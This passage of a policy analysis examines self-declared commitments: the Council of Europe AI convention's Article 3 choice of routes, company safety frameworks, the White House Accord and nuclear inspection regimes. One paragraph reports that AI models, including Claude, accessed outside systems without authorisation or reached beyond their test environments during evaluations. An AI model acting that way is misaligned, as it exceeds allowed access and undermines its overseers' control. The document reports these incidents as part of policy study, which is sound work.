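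Article 3 distinguishes AI activities carried out by or for public authorities from other private activities. Under paragraph 1(a), each party must apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Paragraph 1(b) covers all other AI activities by private actors. A state may choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" only for activities under paragraph 1(b). For example, if a software company runs an AI system that assesses welfare claims for a ministry, the state must apply the convention to that system. If the company sells the same system to a bank for assessing loan applications, the state's duties depend on its declaration.

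### From direct coverage to a choice

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) reconstructs the drafting from the versions that the negotiators released. The first public draft, the "Zero Draft" of June 2022, applied to AI activities whether a public body or a company carried them out. It defined AI "providers" and "users", which allowed it to regulate companies directly. It also gave "AI subjects" the right to see the relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. The draft sorted systems by level of risk and provided for bans on those with unacceptable risk.

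The revised draft of early 2023 no longer included the levels of risk. In July 2023 a new working draft removed the direct regulation of companies and almost all the individual rights. That draft kept the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the final Article 15 only obliges states to "seek to ensure" that people receive such notice, "as appropriate for the context". By March 2024 the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) contained the clause on choosing and declaring a route in almost its final wording. A later addition, in the final Article 36, expressly lists these declarations among the documents of which the Council's Secretary General must notify other governments.

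It is hard to establish why the negotiators made these changes. The drafting group met in confidence, and the secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that the preparatory papers, including individual states' positions, were not open to the public. This is normal for the Council of Europe, which in the 1960s rejected a proposal to publish such papers. A 2020 feasibility study does give some general reasons for preferring a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the detail to states. It says that detailed rules on AI might be premature and might obstruct innovation, and that more states would accept a looser text.

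Civil-society groups complained that the negotiators had weakened the safeguards to suit states outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, and that American pressure had shut non-governmental organisations out of the drafting. The Council of Europe says that 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Both accounts of participation can be true, since observers could attend the plenary sessions while the drafting group worked in private.

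The published drafts support the complaint that protection fell, and Stoyanova agrees that it did. The drafts show less clearly who was responsible. The committee described the revised Zero Draft as the work of its chair and secretariat, so the July 2023 text may have been the first to reflect what governments in general would accept, and any of those governments could have wanted companies excluded.

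### What "address" requires

The Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention is the best available guide to what the negotiators agreed on, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. According to paragraph 29, part of which Stoyanova quotes, addressing risks "is not merely acknowledging those risks", so a state must have appropriate measures in place. But the obligation "does not necessarily require additional legislation", and states may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". The drafters add that the duty is binding but the nature of the measures can vary.

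A state could therefore try to meet a binding duty by asking its companies to make non-binding promises. Elsewhere, the Explanatory Report mentions industry agreements and self-regulation among the possible measures. It also explains that "adopt or maintain", a phrase used throughout the convention, lets states rely on existing laws as well as new ones. A state whose laws already suffice can comply without changing anything.

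A state that takes the first route has to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. These chapters cover matters such as equality, privacy, transparency, risk management and remedies. Much of their wording is also flexible, and Stoyanova finds the two routes hard to tell apart. An example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to members of a minority, and the state has done one of three things about such systems.

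| What the state has done | Principles and obligations | Other appropriate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Breach | Breach |
| Issued a voluntary code for banks | Probably a breach | Possibly enough |
| Kept its existing banking and equality laws | Enough if they also provide for records, complaints and risk assessment | Probably enough |

The routes differ in the middle row. Article 14 calls for measures that include "an effective possibility" for people to complain to the competent authorities, and a code that banks are free to ignore does not provide one. Even this is open to argument, because Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that the state's other international obligations do. On the second route, the refused customer's government could reply that it never undertook to provide a complaints procedure for private lending.

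How much a state on the second route must do depends on whether its duty concerns effort or outcome. In paragraph 38, on the related duty to protect human rights, the drafters refer to an "obligation of result". Stoyanova calls this confusing, because AI systems will sometimes cause harm whatever a government does, and human-rights courts ask whether the government acted reasonably given what it knew. An obligation of conduct fits the text better, because Article 1 requires measures to reflect the "severity and probability" of harm, the same two factors the International Court of Justice uses to set the standard of due diligence.

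On that reading, a voluntary code might be enough for systems that recommend films, but it would be much harder to defend for systems that decide who gets a job or a loan, particularly after evidence of discrimination had emerged. The drafters expect states on the second route to develop their approach over time. But they leave each state to balance the competing interests, which gives a cautious government many arguments to defend its approach.

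### Are general duties weaker duties?

Critics of the convention tend to compare it with the EU's AI Act of 2024, a much longer law that regulates companies directly and imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Stoyanova argues that the convention's obligations are not necessarily weaker because they are more abstract, since detailed categories also create ways to avoid obligations.

The AI Act lists areas in which systems normally count as high-risk, including employment, education and asylum. Under Article 6(3), however, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A company might claim this exception for software that sorts job applications before a recruiter reads them, though it is not available for systems that profile individuals.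 What counts as narrow or preparatory is open to dispute. The convention has no such threshold and covers any system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, though the measures it requires vary with the risk.

The argument is sound about the scope of the duty. But general wording becomes demanding only when someone applies it to cases, as European courts did with the ban on anti-competitive agreements. Stoyanova suggests that the European Court of Human Rights could do this, since it often draws on other treaties when it interprets its own. A principle such as "individual autonomy" could then acquire specific content, perhaps including a right to refuse an automated decision in some situations. When Stoyanova was writing, the court had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system.

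Stoyanova concludes that the convention largely fails at one of its original purposes, which was to spell out what existing human rights require of those who use AI. The drafters state that no provision is intended to create new human rights.

### Security, defence and research

Whichever route a state declares, the convention excludes matters of national defence altogether. The state also need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", even when a company carries them out, though the state must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions.

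The second exclusion, in Article 3(2), is broad, but it defers less to the state than the trade clause on measures a state "considers necessary" for its security, because it does not make the state's opinion the test. According to the Explanatory Report, the exclusion applies only to the extent that an activity actually relates to national security, so the convention still applies to the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. It normally applies to ordinary policing too. An outside body could therefore find that a government had stretched the exclusion too far, but none has the authority to rule on this.

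The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company can thus train a system without the convention applying, but once the system is available, its design and development should in principle comply as well. The parties are still supposed to exchange information about risks that emerge in research.

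Since the convention allows no reservation except the one for federal states, a government that does not want the convention's principles to govern companies has to use the choice in Article 3. One advantage over a reservation is that the government keeps the basic duty to address the risks. However, other governments do not get the formal right to object that a reservation would give them.

### Three declarations from 21 signatories

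Norway made its declaration on the day the convention opened for signature, 5 September 2024. In a single sentence it undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, without naming a law or setting a date.

The European Union signed the same day but made its declaration only when it ratified, in May 2026. It undertook to apply the same chapters to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. It will do so "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and added that other EU laws may contribute.

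Ukraine declared its route when it signed in May 2025. In the full text in the Treaty Database, it promises measures "in a manner consistent with the object and purpose of the Convention", which Article 3 already requires of every party. The declaration therefore adds only the choice of route to what was already in the treaty.

It is debatable whether this is a proper declaration. Article 3 obliges each party to "specify" how it intends to implement its duty, "either" by the first route "or" by the second. Read literally, this favours Ukraine, because a state need only name a route. But the drafters explain that declarations are meant to provide legal certainty and transparency, and a promise of unnamed measures provides little of either. Given that purpose, a state on the second route should at least say what kind of measures it has in mind. Ukraine has been at war for as long as the convention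 has existed and could reasonably say that it will add the details later. It can amend the declaration, and it has not yet ratified the convention.

The other 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, had not declared a route by October 2026. A state may wait until it ratifies to declare one, as the EU did, so the number of declarations is a poor guide to what the signatories will eventually choose.

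It is also unclear when they will have to. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes Switzerland as still discussing its path to ratification in September. The convention still needs four ratifications besides the EU's. If all four came on 10 December 2026, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

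### When the declared pathway is a law that its author can amend

The EU's declaration is the most informative of the three because it refers to a statute that anyone can read. But the EU can amend that statute without changing the declaration, a problem that Norway's declaration does not raise.

The EU amended its AI Act less than eight weeks after filing its declaration under the convention. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contained a draft of the declaration in June 2025. In November the Commission proposed amending the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU filed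 the declaration, almost unchanged from the draft, in May 2026 and adopted the amendment on 8 July.

The amendment mainly delays when duties apply. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moves by a year, to August 2028.

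The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory systems, and says the changes should not reduce the level of protection. These reasons are plausible, because companies cannot easily comply with requirements whose technical details do not exist yet. But a person treated unfairly by a credit-scoring system in 2027 will lack safeguards that the original Act would have provided.

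Besides the delay, the amendment loosens one duty and adds a ban. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against such use.

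Such a change cannot break the declaration at present, because the convention is not in force. Until it is, the EU has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and a delay with stated reasons hardly does that. If the convention had entered into force on 1 April 2027, however, there would be eight months in which the EU was bound to apply the convention's principles to companies while a central part of its chosen law did not yet apply. The EU would then need a defence, and it would probably have a good one in its data-protection and equality laws, which the declaration leaves room for, and in the parts of the AI Act already in operation.

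The EU chose the route that commits it to applying the convention's principles and obligations, and the AI Act is only its means of doing so. If legislators cut the Act below what those principles require, the EU would be in breach and could not use its own law as an excuse. By contrast, a state that took the second route and named a statute as its "appropriate measures" could amend the statute, describe the new version as equally appropriate and, if necessary, update its declaration. The choice of route therefore protects other parties better than naming a law does.

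The convention also does not penalize such an amendment. A party owes the others no compensation, unlike a World Trade Organization member that withdraws a services commitment, and it does not have to notify them when it amends the law behind its declaration. EU legislation is public, so other governments could follow this change in detail. Where a state relies on unpublished guidance or private agreements with companies, other governments might learn of a change only from its next periodic report, if at all.

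### Who could find a declaration inadequate?

The main body for reviewing declarations is the Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Article 23 directs it to consider problems with the convention, including the effects of "any declaration made under this Convention". It may also recommend how to interpret particular terms. Its recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expect parties to take them into account in good faith. If the Conference agreed on what "appropriate" measures must include, a court might later treat that agreement as evidence of the term's meaning, much as the International Court of Justice used conference decisions to interpret the Paris Agreement.

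Unlike the expert reviewers under the Paris Agreement, the Conference can discuss whether a state's measures are adequate. But it has no fixed timetable, and it must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, including those on what states must report. One government that persistently objects can therefore prevent it from adopting a rigorous form of review. The government whose declaration is in question will also take part in the Conference.

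The Conference's weakness compared with a UN treaty body is therefore its lack of independence. It may seek expert advice and hold public hearings where appropriate. The convention leaves the parties to decide whether the Conference's rules will let civil-society groups submit their own accounts alongside each state's report. If the rules allow this, the Conference could reproduce the part of human-rights reporting that is best supported by evidence.

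Other outsiders have narrower roles:

- Each party must set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. That body supervises the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so it may have little to enforce in a state that has chosen voluntary measures. The Explanatory Report also allows the oversight function to sit within a government body.
- Another party can raise a dispute, but Article 29 provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that both sides choose. There is no automatic right to go to court or arbitration.
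- The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints that a state failed to protect someone from a company, under its own convention. It could draw on the AI convention in doing so, but it has no jurisdiction over Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay.

So any party could call Ukraine's declaration inadequate, and the Conference could recommend that Ukraine say more. Nobody could order it to.

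### Article 3(1)(b) on the four tests

The three declarations do about equally well on legal force. Once the convention applies to a party, both "shall address" and the requirement to file a declaration are binding on it. The declarations differ more on the other tests.

| | Norway | European Union | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: what would plainly be a breach? | Leaving out a required element, such as any way to complain | The same, with a published law to check | Doing nothing, or almost nothing |
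| Outside judgment: who could say so? | Other governments, and the human-rights court indirectly | Other governments, and EU courts where EU law applies | Other governments, and the human-rights court indirectly |
| Effect: has the duty changed anything? | Too early to say | Probably very little so far | Too early to say |

The EU scores low on effect because it promised to do what it had already decided to do. Its declaration refers to the AI Act, one of the most detailed AI laws in the world, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks before the convention opened for signature. The promise therefore had almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. The convention could matter more if a later legislature wanted to repeal large parts of the Act, because other parties could then object that the EU owed them a replacement.

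The convention could have a larger effect in a state that currently has few rules for companies, because that state would have more to change. Such a state is also the most likely to choose "other appropriate measures". It would have up to two years after joining to first report on them, so if Ukraine were among the first parties on 1 April 2027, other governments might not learn what its measures were until spring 2029.

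## What the record predicts for AI safety agreements

The AI convention has no results to examine yet, but older treaties do. The table grades it beside four other kinds of self-declared commitment.

| | Legal force | Content | Outside judgment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty reservations | Strong for the duties a state keeps | Clear if the reservation is narrow, almost none if domestic law comes first | Weak: states seldom object, and treaty bodies cannot bind them | Unclear |
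| Trade schedules | Strong | Strong | Strong until 2019, weak since, because the loser can block a ruling | Little in the gambling dispute |
| Climate pledges | Strong for filing a plan and taking measures, disputed for ambition | Clear on filing, vague on ambition | Fair for performance, almost none for ambition outside national courts | Some, of disputed size |
| Human-rights reporting | Strong for the treaty's duties, none for the committees' advice | Fair | Fair: independent experts who cannot give orders | Modest, after repeated reviews |
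| AI convention | None until it enters into force, then strong | Fair on the first route, slight on the second | Weak: a conference of governments | Too early to say |

Every case rates fairly well on legal force once the treaty applies, so a treaty's legal form is a poor guide to whether it will change anything. The cases differ more in how far outsiders judge a state's compliance. In human-rights reporting, independent experts question the same state repeatedly. There is also some of the better evidence of an effect there, but five cases are too few to show that the questioning is the reason.

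### What should carry over

An AI agreement that lets each member write its own terms should attract many members, because joining requires little of them. Most will eventually file the required document, often late. The documents will be clear about procedure but vague about anything burdensome, such as when a developer has to stop. Reviewers will be allowed to check whether a document is complete, but not to decide whether its contents are good enough.

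The Paris Agreement has all these features, and governments have similar reasons to want them for AI. A government that does not know which safeguards work, or which of its companies will lead in two years, will prefer an agreement it can adjust.

### Where AI differs

Only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, can build the most capable AI systems, so reviewers should be able to examine every important developer several times a year. But the small number also weakens the best argument for self-written pledges, which is that they bring in more members. In the simplified model of climate bargaining, self-written pledges did better than joint bargaining because 21 states joined instead of three. If only three states matter, they cut 9 units in total by bargaining jointly and 3.6 by writing their own pledges.

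Secrecy also makes self-declaration less reliable. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and former prisoners can describe conditions in a prison. But the important facts about an AI model, such as how it behaved in testing, are usually known only inside the company. Some of this secrecy is justified. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) accept that a company could make its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) less secure by fully disclosing how it protects them.

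The pace of change is a problem for both designs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that Microsoft has committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months. At that pace, Microsoft could re-evaluate its models four times before a party to the AI convention had to submit its first report. Slow reviews will therefore describe models that companies have already replaced. But a fixed common limit can also go out of date, and a state can update its own declaration faster than a conference can amend a treaty.

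A single defector also does more damage under an AI safety agreement than under a climate agreement. Emission cuts add up, so State B's cut of 15 units helps whatever other states do. Some AI dangers depend much more on the least careful developer. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose six companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and good safeguards reduce each company's chance to 0.2 percent.

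| What the six companies do | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| None adopts the safeguards | 11.4% |
| All adopt them | 1.2% |
| Five adopt them and the sixth carries on as before | 3.0% |
| Five adopt them and the sixth takes more risks to overtake them, raising its own chance to 10 percent | 10.9% |

The third row shows that the other companies' care still has some benefit when one company defects. But if the defector takes advantage of their caution, it can cancel nearly all of that benefit, even though five of the six companies have complied.

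A government gains no advantage when its neighbour stops torturing prisoners, but it may gain a good deal when a competitor stops training a powerful model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Under a self-declared pathway, this fear should lead states to make shallow pledges. But rivalry also helps, because it gives states a strong reason to watch for each other's violations and complain, whereas governments rarely object to human-rights reservations because they gain little by it.

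### Twenty companies and their frameworks

AI companies have already made several self-declared commitments. These have no force in international law because they are not treaties, but they offer an early test of the other expectations.

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (21 May 2024) at the summit, and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and limit severe risks. The law firm Freshfields explains that each company was to set its own thresholds for "intolerable" risk and release them before a summit in France in early 2025. If a company could not keep risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

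Membership was wide, as the treaty record would suggest. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that China's government did not sign the declaration that other governments made in Seoul, but the Chinese company Zhipu AI accepted the company commitments. Two more Chinese companies took part. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework.

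METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

The French summit opened on 10 February 2025, the day new climate plans were due. Nine months later, 60 percent of the companies had published a framework, and about 58 percent of the Paris Agreement's parties had filed a plan. The figures are close by coincidence, but companies did not find it much easier than governments to file on time. Three of the twelve companies that published, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can account for at most nine of the frameworks.

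The twelve frameworks were thin on content. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The benchmark is harsh for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice already found in each of the other frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so the difficulty of the subject cannot explain all of the low scores.

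The frameworks were clearest about procedure. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but none reached 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Paris Agreement's expert reviewers work under much the same restriction.

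Companies have also weakened some commitments when revising their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies did not always justify these changes clearly, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. There is a serious argument for dropping the commitments, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but the Seoul promise has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Canada also left the Kyoto Protocol before its obligations became expensive, but it had to withdraw from a treaty to do so, while Anthropic only had to rewrite its own policy.

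### How many promises did companies keep?

The most detailed count covers an earlier set of pledges, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent.

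A company with a low score may have kept its commitment without publishing anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, a subject on which some silence is sensible. A high score can be equally misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them made no models that produce either. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway, so this commitment had almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' terms.

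The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged less than 45. The first group had slightly more time, but both had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. Von Stein found the same pattern among IMF members. The scores therefore measure how closely companies' conduct matched their pledges, but they do not measure how much of that conduct the pledges caused.

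The commitments also created no mechanism for monitoring what companies did. The G7 group of large democracies has gone somewhat further with its Hiroshima Process, which produced an international code of conduct with 11 commitments. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has invited companies to answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and has published their answers. This makes companies easier to compare. But unlike a UN human-rights review, the process has no independent committee to question the companies or tell them where they fall short. If repeated questioning is what improves conduct, publishing the answers will achieve much less.

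### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement.

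The signatories had recent incidents in mind. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

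The commitment became more specific on 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with the government. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. A company that has not hired an auditor by the first deadline will clearly have missed its commitment, a judgment nobody could have made in September.

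The final item is softer. Each company "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Governments negotiating the Paris Agreement also softened commitments through their choice of verbs.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditors will report to the company's board, whereas Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants them to report to a federal agency. That change would strengthen outside oversight more than setting a deadline would, because a board can withhold a damaging report. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues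 studied promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The Accord may still have some depth. In late 2025 the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) mentioned outside expertise but did not commit the companies to an independent audit. An auditor would be a real addition for those companies if it had access to their models and could criticise freely.

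### Should an agreement begin with self-written pledges?

Supporters of self-declared commitments first argue that rivals will accept them. Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, and six competitors signed the Accord with a president who opposes new AI rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open. The Accord's text acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law.

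Wang and colleagues also propose improving voluntary commitments rather than abandoning them. They want each promise to fit the company making it and to specify what counts as fulfilling it. Companies would publish evidence of what they had done, for instance in a report six months after signing.

Some tightening has already happened. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Companies once wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and the frameworks now have legal consequences in two large markets, which is the best evidence for starting with loose terms.

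But unlike a legislature, which can bind a company that disagrees, a treaty generally cannot hold a state to stricter terms it refuses. Near-term climate pledges, for instance, have barely improved in ten years. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, and Stelling and colleagues report that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

Advocates of common limits think starting with loose commitments is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Governments that trust the pledge may then put off the rules they need. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026.

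Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, went further that November and published a draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a newer public campaign, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI development.

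These proposals have their own weaknesses. The institute's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could confirm that a company had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, someone would still have to show that the limit made the world safer. The whaling quotas were common limits too, but governments set them too high to protect the whales.

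The choice between self-written commitments and common limits should depend on the harm. The harm from biased lending adds up case by case, so one careless state does not undo another's good work, and a self-written commitment with regular review can be useful. The argument for common limits is much stronger if a single developer could cause a disaster. The small number of developers also makes such limits more practical than Kyoto's were. Governments could still use declarations to report facts that others can check against the common limit, but not to set their own limits.

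### Forecasts that could fail

The record supports five forecasts, each of which events could prove wrong.

1. All six signatories of the Accord will have announced an external auditor by the end of January 2027. By the end of that year, no more than two will have published an auditor's own judgment of whether their safeguards are adequate. Three or more such reports would suggest that voluntary pledges can produce better outside judgment than the treaty record implies.
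2. When the AI convention has ten parties, most of those that have chosen "other appropriate measures" will not have named a particular law or programme in their declarations. The forecast fails if at least half of them have.
3. If any of the eight Seoul signatories without a full framework publishes one before 2028, it will be a company that Californian or European rules give a legal reason to do so. A framework from a company under no such pressure would show that the original promise still had some influence.
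4. No signatory of the Accord will hold back a finished model for more than six months under its own framework while a rival sells a comparable one. This is the least certain of the five, because a company may fear lawsuits or public anger more than it fears losing customers.
5. If the United States and China agree on a common limit without any means of checking it, the limit will be one that neither country then has to change its plans to meet, as with the American missile launchers in the first strategic arms agreement. An unverified deal that made either country stop a training run already under way would be strong evidence against the whole argument from rivalry.

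## Declarations checked by inspectors: nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, states use declarations to report facts rather than to set their own limits. The treaty sets the ban, each state declares what it has, and inspectors check it. Verification means that someone other than the state tests its declaration against evidence the state does not fully control. Unlike the Paris Agreement's reviewers, these inspectors are allowed to say that the contents of a declaration are wrong.

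A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something it lists is false, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves something out. A shopkeeper who understates the takings from one till has filed an incorrect tax return. A shopkeeper who reports three tills accurately but omits a fourth has filed an incomplete one, and an auditor who checks only those three will find no error.

### Counting declared material

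Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all parties except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to make nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, a system of checks run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state reports what nuclear material it has and where, supplies the designs of its facilities and keeps both up to date. Inspectors weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

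Much of this is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should then hold 110. If inspectors measure 109.8, the difference may well be measurement error. If they measure 100, the operator has to explain a shortfall of 10 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

### What a random sample can catch

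Inspectors can rarely examine everything, so they often check a sample. Suppose a state declares 100 sites, its entries for five of them are false, and inspectors visit 20 at random. They miss all five false entries only if those sites are among the 80 they don't visit. The chance of that is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32 percent, which leaves a 68 percent chance of catching at least one false entry.

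| Declared sites inspected | Chance of catching at least one of the 5 false entries | Chance of visiting a site the state never declared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 0 |
| 20 | 68% | 0 |
| 50 | 97% | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a false site when they visit it. If they recognise one only half the time, 20 visits have a 41 percent chance of catching at least one false entry. With perfect recognition, if the same five entries stay false and inspectors draw a fresh sample of 20 the next year, the chance of catching at least one over the two years rises from 68 to 90 percent.

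The last column never changes because inspectors draw their sample from the state's own list. A government that wants to cheat is therefore better off leaving a site off the list than lying about a listed one. This would apply to data centres as well as nuclear plants.

### Three declarations from the early 1990s

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. With help from a defector, they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. When inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, Iraqi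 guards fired shots into the air.

The first problem with North Korea's declaration was its correctness. In May 1992 the country reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its laboratory and dated them. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, and separation removes the americium already there, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions over about three years.

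That raised the question of how much more plutonium there was. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, which might have answered the question. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and the next month gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

South Africa had the opposite problem, because it had to prove that it was hiding nothing. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991, but did not admit this publicly until March 1993. Inspectors could not count weapons that no longer existed, so they used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much enriched uranium it could have made, and compared the result with what South Africa had declared. They also visited former weapons sites and interviewed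 staff. The IAEA concluded that the two amounts were consistent. Such an audit cannot account for every kilogram, so the conclusion also depended on the government opening its files and letting inspectors go where they asked.

### What the 1997 protocol added

After Iraq, the IAEA's board affirmed that safeguards agreements already required complete declarations, but inspectors lacked a practical way to check them. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 is a template for a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its factories for parts such as enrichment centrifuges, its exports of specialised equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more kinds of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

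The wider declaration makes a secret programme harder to hide because inspectors can compare its parts. They can ask why a state mines more uranium than its declared reactors can use, or makes more centrifuges than its declared plant holds. The IAEA normally draws conclusions only about the material a state has declared, but if the protocol is in force and the agency has done enough checking, it may conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

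More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, so a state that is hiding something can decline the part of the system most likely to find it.

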